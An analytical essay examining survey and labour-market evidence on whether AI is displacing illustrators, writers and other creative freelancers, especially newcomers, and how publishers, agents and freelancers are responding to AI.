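Differences between fields can make agents look protective when they aren't. Suppose AI takes 10% of illustrators' jobs in publishing and 50% in advertising, whether or not they have an agent. Suppose also that illustrators with agents do 80% of their work in publishing, while those without agents do 20%.

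| | Illustrators with agents | Illustrators without agents |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in publishing, out of 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Publishing jobs lost (10%) | 8 | 2 |
| Jobs in advertising, out of 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Advertising jobs lost (50%) | 10 | 40 |
| Total lost | 18 | 42 |

Illustrators with agents lose 18% of their jobs and the others lose 42%. The whole gap is a selection effect, because illustrators with agents do more of their work in publishing, where AI takes less work than in advertising. The share of work that is in publishing differs by 60 percentage points between the two groups, and the two fields' losses differ by 40 points, which produces the gap of 24 points (60% of 40). A survey that reported only the totals would seem to show that agents save a great deal of work. If AI took only ten points more work in advertising than in publishing, the same imbalance would produce a gap of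 six points.

The imbalance could also be reversed, with illustrators who have agents doing most of their work in advertising. Agents have good reasons to look for advertising jobs, since the budgets are larger and their commission grows with the fee. The figures in the table would then swap, and illustrators would appear more likely to lose work because they had an agent.

Comparing illustrators within the same field would remove this error, but it could hide a real benefit of having an agent. For example, an illustrator might do mostly advertising work until an agent introduces her to book publishers. Because of that introduction, she loses 18% of her jobs overall instead of 42%. But she loses 10% of her publishing jobs, like everyone else in publishing, so a comparison within that field would show no benefit from her agent. Researchers therefore need to know whether illustrators moved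 into publishing because of their agents or were already there when the agents signed them.

### Career stage

*The state of the creative industry 2026* (May, 2026) presents a survey of people across the creative professions by the magazine Creative Boom. It had 882 respondents, mostly in the United Kingdom and the United States, and nearly half had more than ten years' experience, according to the cartoonist Jason Chatfield (2026). Mid-career respondents were the most likely to report burnout in the past year, at 77%, compared with 69% of everyone surveyed. This doesn't support the idea that established workers are comfortable, but burnout is a poor measure of lost work, because a designer can burn out from having too many clients or from working late to find new ones.

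The pricing survey measures the value of experience more directly. Two decades of practice added only about £150 to an illustrator's day rate, according to Scott, and the median rate in the United Kingdom was £350. Clients evidently still paid more for experienced illustrators in 2026, but we would need the same figure from before image generators to know whether this premium has shrunk. Also, only 40 of the 323 illustrators who explained their pricing used a day rate, while half quoted a fee for the whole project.

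Illustratoren Organisation surveyed illustrators who had worked in the field for 13.4 years on average. Of these, 27% had five years of experience or less and 23% had more than twenty. It reports the share who felt AI's effects as a single figure, but a breakdown by years of experience would show whether the effects reached beginners first. Jiang and colleagues also asked about work experience and could make the same comparison with their existing data.

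However, surveys usually ask whether someone has ever lost work to AI, and the answers would be a bad basis for such a comparison. Suppose one in every twenty enquiries goes to AI. An illustrator who receives 40 enquiries a year has an 87% chance of losing at least one, while a newcomer who receives two has a 10% chance. The busy illustrator would probably answer "yes" and the newcomer "no", even though AI takes the same share of enquiries from both on average.

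Busy illustrators are also more likely to find out that they lost work to AI. A regular client may tell an illustrator or her agent that the company generated this year's pictures itself, while a newcomer never hears about the jobs that clients would once have advertised. For both reasons, the surveys' main question tends to make well-connected people look worse off than they are. The AOP's 58% could be higher than the AOI's 46% partly because AOP members had more commissions to lose.

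### What a fair test would need

A researcher would have to measure the percentage of jobs and income each person lost, preferably from invoices, which would also show whether clients kept hiring someone at lower fees. Because the economy was also weak, the researcher would have to compare these losses with those in kinds of illustration that AI affects less.

A test of whether agents protect artists should follow people who were working before 2022, including those who later left the trade, and classify them by whether they had an agent at the start. Agents may drop artists whose commissions dwindle. If a survey records only current representation, it counts those artists as having no agent, and agents appear to have protected the artists they kept.

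Having an agent is also too narrow a measure of connections. In the German survey, only 11% of illustrators worked through an agent, while 96% dealt directly with clients. They found most clients through people they knew or their own websites. Comparing illustrators who have agents with those who don't would put a veteran with ten loyal publishers in the same group as a graduate with none. Researchers should also ask how much of each person's income came from repeat clients and referrals.

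The German survey also included few illustrators with agents, only about 93 people, or 11%. If 63% of all illustrators felt AI's effects, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to ten percentage points between those 93 and the rest. Narrowing that margin to five points would take about 700 people in each group, and a researcher could find that many illustrators with agents only by recruiting through agencies.

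As with the Hollywood screenwriters, even a large survey would have trouble separating an agent's help from the talent that persuaded the agent to sign someone. A researcher could look for agencies that closed because the owner retired or fell ill, since their illustrators would have lost representation for reasons unrelated to their own work. If those illustrators then lost more jobs to AI than similar illustrators whose agencies stayed open, that would be strong evidence that agents protect people.

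Translators would be another useful group to study, especially by comparing those who translate similar texts but differ in whether editors regularly call them. Comparing translators who work on novels for publishers with those who work on manuals and websites for companies would be less informative, since novels are harder for software to translate and literary translators could lose less work for that reason alone.

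## Whether beginners' jobs are disappearing, and whether AI is the cause

Surveys by trade associations mostly reach people who already have a career. Someone who never gets a first commission has little reason to join an association, so these surveys can't measure how many newcomers have failed to get started.

The sociologists Caitlin Petre and Julia Ticona spent a year interviewing authors, screenwriters, voice actors and visual artists about AI. Their New York Times essay, *The Starving Artist vs. A.I*, describes the early career of Karla Ortiz, an illustrator, painter and concept artist from a lower-middle-class background in Puerto Rico. She supported herself at first by colouring comics and making art for video game companies. Ortiz said she could not have lived as an artist without those jobs, and that many people can't find them today because employers use AI instead.

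Ortiz's story illustrates a more general argument that AI takes cheap, routine jobs first, because clients will accept an average result for them. Those jobs pay beginners, give them practice and introduce them to clients. A newcomer who can't get them has no way to build the connections that might protect her later. If this is right, connections could protect today's experienced workers while few newcomers ever reach the same position.

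Petre and Ticona use the argument to answer people who say that AI will replace average artists and spare the best ones. A writer who is average in her twenties may become a great one by her forties, but only if she can afford to keep practising. However, the small jobs worked out for Ortiz, and people who coloured comics for years without meeting anyone useful are less likely to appear in an essay about artists' careers.

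### Do the cheap jobs go first?

Cedric Hohnstadt has been an illustrator for thirty years and has worked for Disney and Hasbro. In *Is AI Killing Illustration?*, he lists the work he expects AI to take over, including stock illustration, cheap colouring books, event fliers, and pictures for blogs and self-published books. Young illustrators used to take such jobs to get experience with clients and build a portfolio of published work. He thinks they will now have to compete for the few small clients who object to AI or don't know how to use it.

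Evidence from picture websites fits the first part of his prediction. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, reports that the introduction of AI on a popular image platform increased sales but displaced human creators. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a site where illustrators post their work. Among illustrators who drew characters from series such as Pokémon, those whose series had been flooded with AI images cut their uploads more. A weak economy can't easily explain that difference, because it would have affected illustrators of every series. But fewer uploads don't necessarily mean fewer commissions, and the illustrators who posted less may not have lost any income.

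Evidence from freelance platforms gives less support to the idea that beginners lose work first. Teutloff and colleagues found that short jobs accounted for most of the lost posts in the work they considered easiest to replace, yet demand for novices fell no faster than demand for experienced freelancers. Experienced freelancers evidently did many of the short jobs too. AI can therefore replace the cheapest work first without reducing demand for beginners more than for anyone else.

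### What do small jobs lead to?

A first job can help a beginner even if the client never hires her again. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) describes a field experiment by the economist Amanda Pallais in which hiring inexperienced workers produced public information about their ability. This information helped the workers when they looked for other jobs, but it didn't benefit the firms that had hired them. Firms therefore hire fewer beginners than would be best for the economy as a whole. This problem existed long before ChatGPT, so AI may be shrinking a supply of first jobs that was already too small.

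Pallais's workers gained a public reputation. Private connections are harder to study, and small jobs probably differ a lot in how often they lead to one. Suppose a beginner does 20 small jobs in a year. Ten are for bloggers and other clients with hardly any budget, each with a 1% chance of becoming a regular client. The other ten are for publishers and game studios that commission art all the time, each with a 9% chance.

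| Jobs she can still get | Chance of gaining at least one regular client |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 65% |
| Only the ten for publishers and studios | 61% |
| Only the ten for bloggers and similar clients | 10% |

If AI takes the bloggers' jobs, she loses half her jobs but hardly any of her chance of a lasting connection. If it takes the publishers' and studios' jobs, she loses almost all of that chance. Much of the work on Hohnstadt's list resembles the bloggers' jobs, while Ortiz's comics and games resemble the publishers' and studios' jobs. How much AI harms newcomers' connections therefore depends on which small jobs it takes, which a count of lost jobs doesn't show.

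The bloggers' jobs may still matter because they pay. A beginner who can't cover her rent may give up before she meets an art director who would have hired her again. Good Wives and Warriors built their portfolio mostly through unpaid work, which is possible only for people with another source of money.

### Lost jobs in American creative industries

*AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026) reports that American creative industries have lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the most recent year. Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of their total, and written publishing lost more than 70,000. Before this, media employment had fallen this fast for this long only during the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and America is not in a general recession now.

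Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every part of the digital arts is losing jobs while live entertainment is growing. But he warns that it is extremely difficult to prove how many of these losses AI caused. Media companies are reluctant to discuss their use of it because they fear a public backlash and want to protect their copyrights. The losses may also have other causes, since Hollywood companies have merged and moved production abroad, and audiences have switched from films and television to social media. Newspapers and magazines have been cutting jobs for decades.

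The growth of live entertainment doesn't show whether AI caused the job losses, because social media would also hurt television more than concerts. The figures cover whole industries, so they don't show how many of the lost jobs would have gone to beginners.

Job losses among experienced staff can affect freelancers too. When a magazine dismisses an art director, the illustrators she used to hire lose a connection. She may also start freelancing and compete with newcomers for small jobs.

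### Artists' earnings, jobs and hours

If AI were harming artists, those whose work it can do should have fallen behind other artists. The economist Christos Makridis tested this with American data from 2017 to 2024 in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (2025), which the Journal of Cultural Economics published in 2026. He ranks artistic occupations by their *AI exposure*, which he estimates as the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could plausibly do or help with.

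The scores differ widely by occupation, according to Makridis's *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, written for the polling company Gallup. Composers and music directors score about 0.70, special effects artists and animators 0.54, and art directors around 0.50. Actors score about 0.18 and dancers 0.04.

| Outcome | More exposed artists compared with less exposed ones |
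|---|---|
| Earnings | No clear difference; census data show a modest rise in 2023 that partly faded in 2024 |
| Employment | Weaker growth in 2023 in some comparisons |
| Hours | A clearer rise from 2022, lasting through 2024 |

ChatGPT probably did not start the rise in hours, because it came out only at the end of November 2022. Artists may have worked longer since then because they were trying out AI tools, or because they needed more jobs to earn the same income.

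Makridis prefers the census data because they include the many artists who freelance, while the employment statistics mostly cover salaried staff. This makes his study more relevant to illustrators than most research on AI and jobs. It is good evidence against a general collapse in artists' earnings by 2024, but it can't show whether beginners were shut out, because the average doesn't include those who gave up.

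The index is also a poor guide to some visual trades, because it measures what language models can do, while illustrators and photographers compete mainly with image generators. Makridis said in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026) that "the standard errors were high", meaning the estimates are imprecise. He also said the effects may change as AI and its use develop.

### Young employees in exposed jobs

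Researchers who study employees can separate beginners from others by age. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their August 2026 update covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American employees a month.

They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed groups had about 89 at the end and the others about 110, so young employment in the exposed groups was 19% lower than if it had kept pace. This shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

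Employers mostly created this gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose their jobs more often than others. The declines were largest where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them learn or improve their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge people gain through practice. If so, experienced employees are safer because of what they know, whether or not they have good connections.

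The table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the groups most and least exposed to AI. The gap between these groups shrinks when the researchers allow for other differences between occupations.

| What the comparison allows for | How far the most exposed group fell behind |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
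| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, which could be chance |

It is unclear which figure is closest to AI's effect. If the pandemic damaged students' education, graduates may have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, and the 9-point estimate is better. But if AI replaces what people learn in college, allowing for degrees removes part of AI's effect.

The payroll data may also overstate the gap nationally. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points at ADP's clients and 2 points in a large census survey, although the two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services. In a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say they can't yet establish how much of the gap AI caused.

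Eckhardt and Goldschlag, cited by Brookings, found that unemployment rose less in occupations with higher AI exposure. But the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, as Ozimek and Goldschlag point out, so it leaves out graduates who have stopped looking. It is especially uninformative about freelancers, because an illustrator with an occasional commission may still count as employed.

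### Interest rates or remote work?

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates discourage companies from hiring. The Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, a critique by Iscenko and Curto Millet, argues that blaming AI for young workers' difficulties is a mistake and puts more weight on explanations like rising interest rates.

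Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that allowing for rates barely changes it. This is a fairly strong reply, but their measure of sensitivity to interest rates uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods. They acknowledge that it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

Lambert and Schindler think remote work explains more of the decline in beginners' jobs than AI does. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners whom they rarely meet, so they may prefer to hire people who already know the job. The jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with, so it is easy to confuse the effects of remote work with those of AI.

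Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered separately, AI and remote work each predicted a large fall in the share of hires going to juniors. When they included both in the same calculation, remote work still predicted the fall, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat this analysis with payroll data and found that AI still predicted a fall. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and advertisements instead of payroll data.

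Remote work is a less convincing explanation for freelance illustrators, who generally worked from home before the pandemic. But they could still find it harder to meet clients who work from home. The agent Jodie Hodges hopes that art directors will pin up her illustrators' pictures, which is less likely if the art department works from home.

### Firms that adopted AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms that use AI with firms that don't. The May 2026 version covers about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms, mainly through their LinkedIn profiles. Firms count as adopters if they have advertised for someone to build generative AI into their work, which 10,433 had done by March 2025.

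Junior employment followed similar trends at adopting and other firms until the end of 2022. It then fell at the adopters and was about 9% lower than at other firms after six quarters, while senior employment showed no similar change in trend. As in the payroll study, junior employment fell mainly because firms hired fewer juniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger's closest evidence on the creative trades is a quote from a recruiter, who said that marketing agencies had "all but stopped requesting entry-level staff".

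The decline in junior hiring began sooner than automation usually takes to affect jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon. AI could then have caused the job losses even if it wasn't yet doing the work, and junior hiring could recover if firms had overestimated the software.

Lambert and Schindler's criticism applies less directly here, because this study compares firms by whether they adopted AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research showing that firms with remote work were more likely to go on to adopt generative AI, so remote work may explain some of this decline too.

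### Why employees are a poor guide to freelancers

Neither study covers freelancers well. Payrolls leave out independent contractors, and Hosseini and Lichtinger counted people's positions at firms. Both also identify beginners by youth or junior job titles, so they would miss someone who starts illustrating at 45.

Freelancers also lack a protection that experienced employees have. A company that needs fewer people can stop recruiting and keep its existing staff, so a slowdown in hiring mostly hurts young people. But clients hire a freelancer again for every job, so if they hire less, she can lose work no matter how long her career has been. This may help explain why experienced employees kept their jobs while top freelancers on Upwork lost at least as much as other freelancers.

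An illustrator whose art director always phones her is closer to an employee, because the art director isn't really making a new choice each time. If connections work like this, the employment studies are a hint that well-connected freelancers will do better than newcomers. Testing this would require data on which freelancers have regular clients, which neither study has.

### What young creatives and their employers report

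In 2026, D&AD, a non-profit that runs design and advertising awards, published two reports that deal directly with creative work. They mostly concern jobs at advertising and design agencies, which employ staff to make campaigns, unlike the agents who represent illustrators.

Its early careers report from November surveyed 3,444 students and recent graduates, 45 practitioners and 20 educators, according to More About Advertising's *Creative roles change in the time It takes students to prepare*. Of the students and graduates, 65% thought the industry had become harder to enter. The barriers they mentioned most were access to networks (54%) and lack of experience (52%). These answers fit the argument that newcomers get stuck because they need contacts and experience to get the first job that would provide them. But beginners could have given the same answers before AI, and the survey doesn't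 show whether more of them now lack contacts.

About 29 of the practitioners (64%) said AI had significantly changed junior roles in their workplace. That is too few people to represent an industry, and a role can change without disappearing.

D&AD interviewed 197 creative leaders in 30 countries for its August report on AI. The interviews totalled 82 hours, or about 25 minutes each, according to May (2026), in *D&AD has a stark message for creatives*. D&AD warns that AI now does the layouts, first drafts and mock-ups through which juniors learned to tell good work from bad. Shutterstock Studios sponsored the report, according to the web page for D&AD's *AI & Creativity Report 2026* (2026).

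Creative leaders know how they learned, and they decide whether to hire juniors, so their warnings deserve some weight. But they may remember routine work more fondly than the juniors who do it. The interviews can't show how many jobs have disappeared, or whether people could learn the same judgement in another way.

### Could shrinking budgets explain it?

Beginners may be short of work for reasons that have little to do with them or with AI. Marcomm News' *The Creative Industry is losing its Juniors* reports that over a million young people in Britain are not in work, education or training, the most in 12 years. That figure covers young people in general, most of whom weren't trying to become illustrators. Within the creative industries, a concept artist may be short of work because Hollywood is producing less, and an editorial illustrator because magazines are closing.

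Some job cuts are less directly connected with AI. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, notes that some companies seem to have dismissed people to free up money for AI investments, or because they had hired too many during the pandemic. Companies may also copy each other. Petre and Ticona apply a 1983 theory by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, who argued that organisations do this when they don't understand a new technology well. A studio might replace juniors with AI because its competitors are doing so, before it knows whether this saves money.

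AI and smaller budgets can also eliminate a job together. Suppose an editor used to pay £200 for a picture and now has only £50. Without AI, she would hire a student for £50. With AI and the old budget, she would still hire an illustrator. The job disappears only because AI arrived and the budget also shrank. If many jobs disappear like this, it makes little sense to divide the losses between AI and budgets, because removing either cause would have saved the jobs.

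The best evidence that AI has an effect of its own comes from comparisons within the same market. Job posts for writing on freelance platforms fell relative to posts for work that chatbots couldn't do, and illustrators on Pixiv withdrew most from the series where AI images were most common. Film cutbacks can't explain either pattern, so AI has very probably replaced some routine writing and image work. The evidence that AI is the main reason for the shortage of junior jobs is weaker, because allowing for education or remote work removes much of the apparent effect.

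### Is correcting AI a way in?

New technology can also create work for beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that research tracking existing occupations will partly miss this. According to Creative Bloq's *Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost*, D&AD wants agencies to redesign junior jobs, rather than preserve the old ones, so that they still teach judgement, for example by having juniors critique what AI produces. But someone who has never made a good layout may not know what is wrong with a bad one. The plan will work only if a senior colleague has time to explain, so it won't help freelancers who work at home without one.

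Freelancers already get work repairing AI images, and more than a third of the illustrators in the AOI's 2026 survey had been asked to do this. There is little evidence about how much of this work goes to beginners. Hohnstadt, an illustrator with thirty years' experience, writes that four clients hired him in one year to make a better version after they failed to get what they wanted from AI. One illustrator's clients can't represent the whole market, but a client whose cheap option has just failed may well look for someone with a proven record.

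A beginner who did get this work would at least meet the client. If she turned an unusable picture into a good one, the client might come to her first next time. That is less likely if the job reaches her through an intermediary or consists of fixing hands in hundreds of generated pictures. The finished picture may also add little to her portfolio, because an art director can't tell how much of it she drew.

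Hohnstadt suggests that talented young illustrators may have to invent projects to show what they can do. An invented book cover can prove that an illustrator draws well, but she isn't paid for it, and there is no client who might recommend her or hire her again.

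## How publishers and agents respond to AI, and what that does to newcomers

A beginner with a portfolio of invented projects still has to persuade an editor, agent or art director to look at it. An experienced illustrator depends on the same people, because her connections protect her only while those people prefer human work. Since 2025 some publishers and agents have promised to keep preferring it, and others have begun to use AI themselves. Those who want human work also need a way to tell whether a stranger made what she is offering.

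### Stamps and pledges

Kevin Duffy founded Bluemoose Books, a small English publisher of literary fiction. According to the University of Cambridge, he said in Collett's report on novelists that Bluemoose is "AI free" and would put a stamp on its covers so that readers could decide for themselves. By October 2025, Bluemoose, Galley Beggar Press, Snowbooks and Scorpius Books were founding partners of Books by People, a company that certifies publishers of human writing. According to Publishers Weekly (2025), the company evaluates sample titles, analyses their text and reviews how the publisher edits its books. Publishers that pass can print its stamp on their covers and appear in a public directory.

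Books by People certifies publishers, so it doesn't check every title. A first novelist at Galley Beggar therefore gets the same stamp as an author with ten books, without having to prove anything to readers, but she needs a contract with a certified publisher first. A single AI-written novel could discredit the stamp on all of a publisher's books, which gives the publisher a reason to be wary of writers it doesn't know.

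Well-known authors can ask their publishers to label their books as human-written. According to The Bookseller, Faber designed a "Human Written" stamp for Sarah Hall's *Helm*, due out in August 2025, at her request. *Helm* was her tenth book, and she had been nominated for the Booker Prize. Faber would have less reason to agree to the same request from a debut novelist.

Publishers give several reasons for rejecting AI. David Kerekes of Headpress told The Mancunion (2026) that he found AI literature "so abhorrent", while George Forster of Comma Press expected that human work would always have a much larger market. Button Poetry objects that AI companies trained their models on stolen books. Upriver Press says in its *Policy on AI and Publishing* that machine-generated text has no copyright protection in the United States, which is bad for publishers as well as authors.

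Publishers who find AI writing abhorrent will probably keep refusing it as it improves, but those who refuse it because of sales or copyright could change course if readers stopped caring or the law changed. The firmest pledges to refuse it also come mostly from small publishers, which can give work to only a small share of the writers and illustrators who want it.

### What Pan Macmillan promised

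Pan Macmillan, one of Britain's largest publishers, answered Collett's findings in an open letter to its authors and illustrators. In the letter, *Response to Dr Clementine Collett's report*, Lloyd, the company's Global AI Lead, calls novelists' loss of income "troubling" and says the company's interests are "entirely aligned" with theirs. She wants AI companies to get permission and pay before they train models on a book. She describes Pan Macmillan as a publisher of human stories by human writers, but says it will also support authors who choose to use AI as a tool.

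Lloyd says the company also uses AI to target and sell books better, and she expects it to help with analysing market data, finding readers abroad and "streamlining the submission process". She doesn't explain what streamlining would involve. It matters a great deal to newcomers whether the software only files manuscripts or helps decide which ones an editor reads.

Publishers and authors both earn more when a book sells more copies, but a publisher can save money on a cover at the illustrator's expense. Lloyd writes that AI should enhance the craft and not replace it, but she makes no specific promise about covers, translations or audiobooks.

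Illustrators saw this problem early. When AI pictures still often had extra fingers, an illustrator who is also an author wrote in The Bookseller that authors have more clout in publishing than illustrators do. The writer doubted that publishers would protect both equally and asked them for a public commitment. An illustrator's agent can argue for her client but can't threaten to take a bestselling novel to another publisher.

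In May 2025 Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, announced that it would offer publishers AI narration and test AI translation. In December 2025 French translators' groups said that Harlequin, the romance publisher, was replacing its regular translators in France with a contractor whose staff correct machine translations. Harlequin's owner, HarperCollins France, said it was running tests. If the translators' groups are right, years of repeat work did not protect these translators once the publisher changed its policy.

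Novelists may also be at risk. Tracy Chevalier, the author of *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, told the University of Cambridge that profit-driven publishers would "almost inevitably" choose AI novels if these were cheaper, because they require no advance or royalties. For now, American publishers have a reason to hold back because AI novels lack copyright.

### Did an agency sign Tilly Norwood?

Agents face a similar choice about whether to represent computer-generated performers. One example is Tilly Norwood, a character that the London company Particle6 presents as an actress. In September 2025 its creator, Eline van der Velden, said she would announce within a few months which agency would represent the character, according to TheWrap's *AI ‘Actress’ Tilly Norwood Will Be Signed by an Agency*.

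Within days, two large Hollywood agencies refused to sign the AI actress Tilly Norwood. "We represent humans," WME's co-chairman Richard Weitz said in TheWrap's *WME Won't Sign AI Actress Tilly Norwood, Leaders Say* (2025), and the president of Gersh called the character "frightening". A year later Norwood still had no agent. *Aktorka wygenerowana przez AI chce zagrać z Tomem Hollandem* (Piwoński, 2026) reports that Van der Velden said Particle6 didn't currently need one. There is no sign that any agency has signed the character since.

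WME's leaders may have been sincere about human connection, but the agency also had a financial reason to refuse Norwood. The actress Melissa Barrera said publicly that she hoped every actor would drop an agent who signed Norwood. An agency that earns its commission from human actors could lose far more from such a boycott than it could earn from one synthetic performer. Actors without agents also benefited from the refusal, even though they had no agent to drop.

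Neither agency made a permanent promise. Mark Shapiro, WME's president, predicted that AI actors would come and said only that this wasn't WME's business "right now". Gersh's president said the agency would have to work out how to handle the question because it would keep coming up.

The refusals also did little to stop Particle6. The company is making Norwood's first feature film, *Misaligned*, itself (Stein, 2026, *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood to Make History in Feature Film Debut 'Misaligned'*). It also makes AI advertising and advises other studios, and Van der Velden says it grew eightfold in a year. A human actor needs an agent to find work and negotiate fees. Norwood is a 15-page prompt that runs on any major language model (Edwards, 2026, *AI actress Tilly Norwood hints that she can tell lies*), so its owner can do both jobs, and studios can deal directly with the owner even if agents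 refuse to represent Norwood.

### When a contract isn't enough

Publishers that ban AI can still end up paying for AI-made work. In November 2026 the fantasy publisher Tor withdrew the cover of Ilona Andrews's *This Crown Will Not Rule Me* after confirming that someone had used generative AI to make it. Tor's contracts with the author and for the art both prohibited this, according to *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI despite no-AI clauses* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software. Two artists gave the first warning in Instagram comments.

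The clause gave Tor grounds to reject the picture but didn't help anyone detect the AI. Andrews now plans to ask for the project files behind every painting she commissions. These files can show an artist's separate layers and earlier stages. She also ended a deal for a drama series over the production company's use of AI.

Newcomers who paint on a computer can save their project files about as easily as veterans can, so both can offer them as proof that they made the work. But the files prove less when an artist draws from an AI-generated reference, and someone at the publisher has to spend time examining them. An art director who has just had to withdraw a cover might prefer to hire an illustrator whose sketches she has seen develop over several jobs.

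### Sorting through more submissions

The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld closed to submissions on 20 February 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, because it was receiving so many AI-written stories. It had received about 500 of them that month, along with about 700 stories written by people. Neil Clarke, its editor, blamed online advice about making easy money with chatbots. The AI stories were bad and he could usually recognise them, but each one took time to reject. Clarkesworld reopened the next month and still refuses AI writing and bans people who send it.

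Clarke worried that the flood of AI-generated submissions would lead magazines to put up more barriers against new writers and writers from other countries. An editor can quickly reduce submissions by considering only authors she has published before, but this excludes every newcomer, however good.

Literary agents already received dozens of queries a day before AI made query letters and manuscripts quicker to write. Few agents publish counts of their queries, so it is hard to know how much the number has grown. An example with invented figures shows why receiving more queries, and more polished ones, could harm newcomers more than either change would alone.

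Suppose an agent used to get 100 queries, ten of them for good manuscripts. Eight of the good manuscripts and 18 of the 90 weak ones came with a polished pitch. With AI, she gets 200 queries, all of them polished, but still only ten are for good manuscripts. Her existing clients also refer ten writers to her, four of them good.

| What the agent reads | Good | Weak | Manuscripts read for each good one |
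|---|---|---|---|
| Polished pitches before AI | 8 | 18 | About 3 |
| Polished pitches with AI | 10 | 190 | 20 |
| Referrals | 4 | 6 | 2.5 |

Before AI, referrals saved the agent little work, because polished pitches from strangers were nearly as promising as referred ones. With AI, she has to read eight times as much to find a good manuscript from a stranger as to find one through referrals. If she has time for 26 manuscripts from strangers, the chance that she reads a newcomer's good book has fallen from 80% to 13%.

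Many agents also ask for opening pages with the query, and a few paragraphs can be enough to rule a book out. If weak manuscripts are easy to reject, as they were at Clarkesworld in early 2023, the example exaggerates the problem. But models now write far better than they did then.

### Why a novel differs from a job application

In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, clients hired the most able coders less often once proposals carried no information. The size of that effect can't be applied to publishing, because publishers and coding clients see different things before they decide.

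Clients on Freelancer.com chose a programmer before any code existed, so they had to guess from the proposal what they would get. An editor considering a first novel has the whole book, and if she reads past a dull query letter, she can still recognize a good writer. The damage should therefore be smaller than in the simulation.

On the other hand, novels take many hours to read, so the pitch still influences which ones an editor opens. A publisher offering a two-book deal is also relying on the author to be able to write the second book, and a first book written with AI help is weaker evidence of that ability. The publisher also needs to know that the author can own and sell the copyright.

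Illustration is closer to the coding jobs. An art director commissions a picture that doesn't exist yet, judging the illustrator by samples, and AI can now produce samples. She can pay a stranger for a sketch first, but she doesn't need one from an illustrator who has worked for her before.

No study has measured whether editors and art directors now rely more on referrals and past credits. Such a shift is plausible because Cui and colleagues found that reputation scores counted for more on Freelancer.com once software wrote cover letters. Publishers' response to suspected AI use gives editors and art directors another reason to rely on referrals and credits.

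### Should a freelancer tell the client?

Freelancers who use AI have to decide whether to mention it. Amazon requires authors who publish through its Kindle service to report AI-generated content. But Coral Hart, who says she has written 370 novels with AI under 21 pen names since 2025, advises authors not to disclose their use of AI, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

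Most people on freelance platforms who don't mention their AI use aren't trying to deceive anyone. Hwang and colleagues interviewed 41 freelancers, and the largest group, 16 of them, disclosed AI use only if the client asked. Some thought raising it was as odd as telling a boss which program they used for email. In a further survey of 100 freelancers, nearly two-thirds believed that clients could usually recognise AI work, though clients were much less confident that they could. These freelancers therefore took a client's silence as permission.

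| View of disclosure | Freelancers | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't required | 54% | 41% |
| Freelancers should volunteer it (for freelancers: would volunteer it) | 9% | 26% |

Written rules on AI didn't remove the misunderstanding between clients and freelancers. Some clients who wrote "no AI" still allowed it for drafts or administrative work. Freelancers tended to overestimate what strict rules allowed and underestimate what permissive rules allowed. Many freelancers saw brainstorming with AI as a minor use, while clients always considered it a major one. When a client had banned AI, freelancers who broke the rule often planned to stay silent, because admitting it would only prove misconduct.

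Freelancers who had already worked under a client's explicit AI policy were better at interpreting new ones. This advantage comes from experience and has little to do with private connections. Newcomers have seen fewer policies, so they are more likely to break one by accident.

Disclosing AI use may also hurt newcomers more than established workers. Hwang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hwang and Yang, which found that revealing AI use harms freelancers with smaller followings. They also cite research in which experienced workers could sometimes present their AI use as a sign of efficiency or sophistication. An unknown illustrator who admits to using AI may therefore lose a job that a well-known one would keep.

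Platform freelancers expect to lose if a dispute arises. They told the researchers that a client could end the contract or demand a refund, and that most of them would accept this, though none had been in such a dispute. An agent could argue the case for an illustrator she represents, but a platform freelancer has to argue it alone.

### Can an unknown writer clear their name?

Some people suspected of using AI have not used it. Novelists told Collett they feared such suspicion could damage their reputations. By August 2026 publishing had a new AI scandal "seemingly every month", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Has Plunged the Book Publishing Industry Into Utter Chaos* (2026).

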